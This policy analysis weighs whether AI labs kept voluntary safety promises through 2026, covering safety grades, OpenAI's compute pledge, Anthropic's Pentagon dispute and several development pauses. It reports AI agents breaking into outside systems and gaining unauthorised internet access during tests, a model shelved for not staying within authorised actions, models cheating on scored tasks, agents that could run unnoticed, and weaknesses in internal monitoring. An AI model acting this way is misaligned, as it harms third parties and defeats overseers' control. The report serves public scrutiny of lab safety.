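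A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public and the others could have been kept in private. High scores can also be uninformative. The companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-made audio and images, partly because those that don't make such models automatically got full marks. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model, so OpenAI could have scored 83% without losing any business.

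At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later gained more signatories.

Groups tracking the Seoul promises mostly check companies' safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that rated each company's policy, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least part of what they promised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts 20 signatories and 12 companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories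 that had published no framework. It also lists IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was about AI on its own devices. METR doesn't grade the documents and warns that listing one is not an endorsement.

Neither tracker can show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid the hardest part of the Seoul promise by setting them high.

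### The latest safety grades

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. They considered 37 indicators in six areas and decided for themselves how to weight them. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta rose to 1.32, while xAI fell to 0.65, a failing grade.

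All three leaders got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling much more advanced AI. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ and a D+. The overall score is an average of the six areas, so a high grade for sharing information can offset a low one for existential safety.

The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It also has views of its own, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

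The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Stuart Russell, one of the index's graders, went further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That overstates the change at Anthropic, which promises to keep some protections whatever its rivals do. A few episodes since 2023 are better evidence than weakened pledges of what a lab will do when it has to choose between its promises and its commercial interests.

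### A fifth of OpenAI's computing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the 20%.

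OpenAI had promised less than many people thought, because the 20% applied only to computing power it had secured by July 2023. The company later put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is only about 2% of the 2025 figure, so OpenAI could have caught up as it grew by using a small share of its capacity.

Keeping the promise would have been harder in 2023 and early 2024. Chips were scarce, ChatGPT's users needed them, and Google was preparing its first Gemini models. Competition may explain why the team went short of chips, but the team may also have lost support inside the company because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023.

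The promise counts as lapsed because OpenAI closed the team to which it had promised the computing power and has published no figures that would let anyone check its progress toward the 20%. OpenAI might argue that safety research by other teams counts toward that share, and that it has until July 2027.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use even after the US government threatened to punish it. After signing its 2025 contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, Harris and Cho quote Anthropic as saying that today's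 models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws. The designations let the government stop its contractors from using Claude in government work.

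Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a California judge ruled that the first was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

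The results differed because the first law requires a bad motive and, in the appeals court's view, the second does not. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. The court thought it was, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

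The appeals court therefore counted Anthropic's willingness to enforce its limits as part of the risk. The government could make the same argument against any lab that insists on its terms of use during a military operation. In October, seventeen former national security officials similarly objected that companies can't keep their safety commitments if the Pentagon may punish any safeguard it dislikes.

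Varona (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider the supply chain risk designation (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The designation was still in force in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned contractors that relying on Claude exposed them to legal risk.

The cost of the refusal is hard to estimate. The whole contract was worth at most about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing contractors as customers could cost more. However, Harris and Cho say that many more people adopted Claude after the dispute, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The refusal may have made money overall, but Anthropic couldn't have known that when it defied its own government in February.

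While Anthropic held to its refusal, its rivals were making deals with the Pentagon, which by 1 May had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. No regulator, accident or lawsuit explains Anthropic's refusal, since the government was pushing for the opposite. The company may have wanted to protect its reputation and keep its staff, but it still kept its commitment.

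Anthropic's limits are narrow. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses and gradually changed course, so by 2026 Anthropic was defending only part of its earlier position. Reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike in the war with Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't cross Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. By the definitions used for other promises, Anthropic kept this one at a cost, or at least at what looked like a serious cost when it decided.

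### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their systems first. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

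Anthropic had not promised to limit the release. It said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the decision, and version 3 of that policy, adopted two months earlier, would have allowed a wider release. So the episode is evidence that Anthropic sometimes shows restraint without a promise, but not that a promise caused the restraint.

Anthropic's main loss was about two months of public sales of its best model. That was probably tolerable, because Anthropic seems to have been ahead of its rivals and it still sold the model to some large customers. It also had trouble supplying enough computing power for its existing customers. Fear of liability would also explain the decision, since criminals could have used a public version to attack thousands of companies.

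Some restrictions later that year came from the government, so they are weak evidence of whether labs keep their promises. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. OpenAI limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

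### Pauses after AI agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the website Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the highest risk level, Critical, until it had worked out adequate safeguards. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. This is probably the closest any lab has come to pausing because its policy required it. But the break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so it's impossible to know whether OpenAI would have paused because of the policy alone.

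OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. It used teams of AI agents to look for further weaknesses in its defenses, fixed the ones they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

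OpenAI had said it would restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it was the only judge of that. It didn't announce that it had resumed until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The public waited twice as long for this news as the pause had lasted. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

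Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 the day before the pause ended. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models throughout, so it gave up research time but little or no immediate revenue.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, when it said its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed training its next model. Its policy required none of these steps, because it had promised only to consider pausing.

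The incidents explain the summer pauses better than the promises do. The known pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came only after agents had got into other people's systems, although METR had already warned of such problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), on its work from March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on their own without any human knowing.

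Self-interest would also have given OpenAI enough reason to stop and fix its security, even if it had never promised to. The company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, and any of them might sue. In September, a US senator began investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do.

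No published promise clearly required this. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee played any part. There is also a simple commercial explanation, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorized. After the summer's break-ins, another incident could also have brought lawsuits or new rules.

The delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 19 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. That was about three to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

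iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the new model cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios in which a model could get a good score without doing the task. This was the lowest rate of any model, and two of Anthropic's best models cheated in 4.1%. But cheating on a task isn't the same as exceeding one's authority, and there is no published result for GPT-6.1 to compare. The tracker is also less independent than its description suggests, because Zico Kolter, who co-founded the company that runs it, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

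| Episode | Was there a promise, and did it require the act? | Cost to the lab | Rivals at the time | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing, 2023–2024 | Yes, but OpenAI reportedly didn't deliver | Scarce chips, if it had delivered | Google was preparing Gemini | Conflict inside OpenAI |
| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes, its existing limits on use | A contract of up to $200 million, and some contractors | Signing classified deals | Reputation and staff |
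| Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | No | About two months of public sales | Probably behind | Liability; scarce computing |
| OpenAI's pauses, August–September 2026 | Partly, for models at the Critical level | A few weeks of research | Releasing models | Break-ins, possible lawsuits and an investigation |
| Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026 | No, only a promise to consider pausing | Several weeks of some training and testing | OpenAI was also pausing | Break-ins and possible lawsuits |
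| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | None known | A delay of three to seven weeks | Releasing models | Product quality; possible lawsuits |

These cases probably make labs look more restrained than they are, because labs usually announce their pauses but have no reason to disclose the times they should have paused and didn't. No lab in these cases voluntarily withdrew a model that the public was already using, which would have cost far more than delaying a new one.

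### Calls to slow down together

When lab employees called for joint restraint in a July 2026 letter, their employers had already said they were open to the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause.

The Future of Life Institute points out that all these statements were heavily conditional. A pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

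Amodei made a more definite offer on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that labs should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

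The two labs made their unilateral promises about the least demanding of the three steps. A lab that hosts evaluators on site gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it doesn't have to slow down unless the evaluators find something and the lab acts on it. METR had also been studying the most capable internal models at both companies for months, so the pledge extended access that the companies already allowed.

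On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The 2023 commitments to the White House had the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues criticized them for having no way to monitor what companies did. The outside auditors could be an improvement if they publish what they find.

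| Pledge | Does it depend on others? | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators inside the lab | No | METR had access to its internal models before the pledge |
| OpenAI: the same | No, though it was matching Anthropic | Partly carried out |
| Anthropic: a policy framework on the pace of development | No | Due by 15 January 2027 |
| Amodei's proposal for labs to coordinate their pace | Yes, on rivals | Still a proposal |
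| Amodei's proposal for global cooperation | Yes, on governments | The United States and China had agreed to talks |
| Six companies: the White House accord | No, each company acts for itself | Signed; voluntary and unenforceable |

OpenAI's evaluators were in place by mid-November, though Zvi Mowshowitz called them only "somewhat embedded". He also listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the labs kept releasing models while they discussed slowing down.
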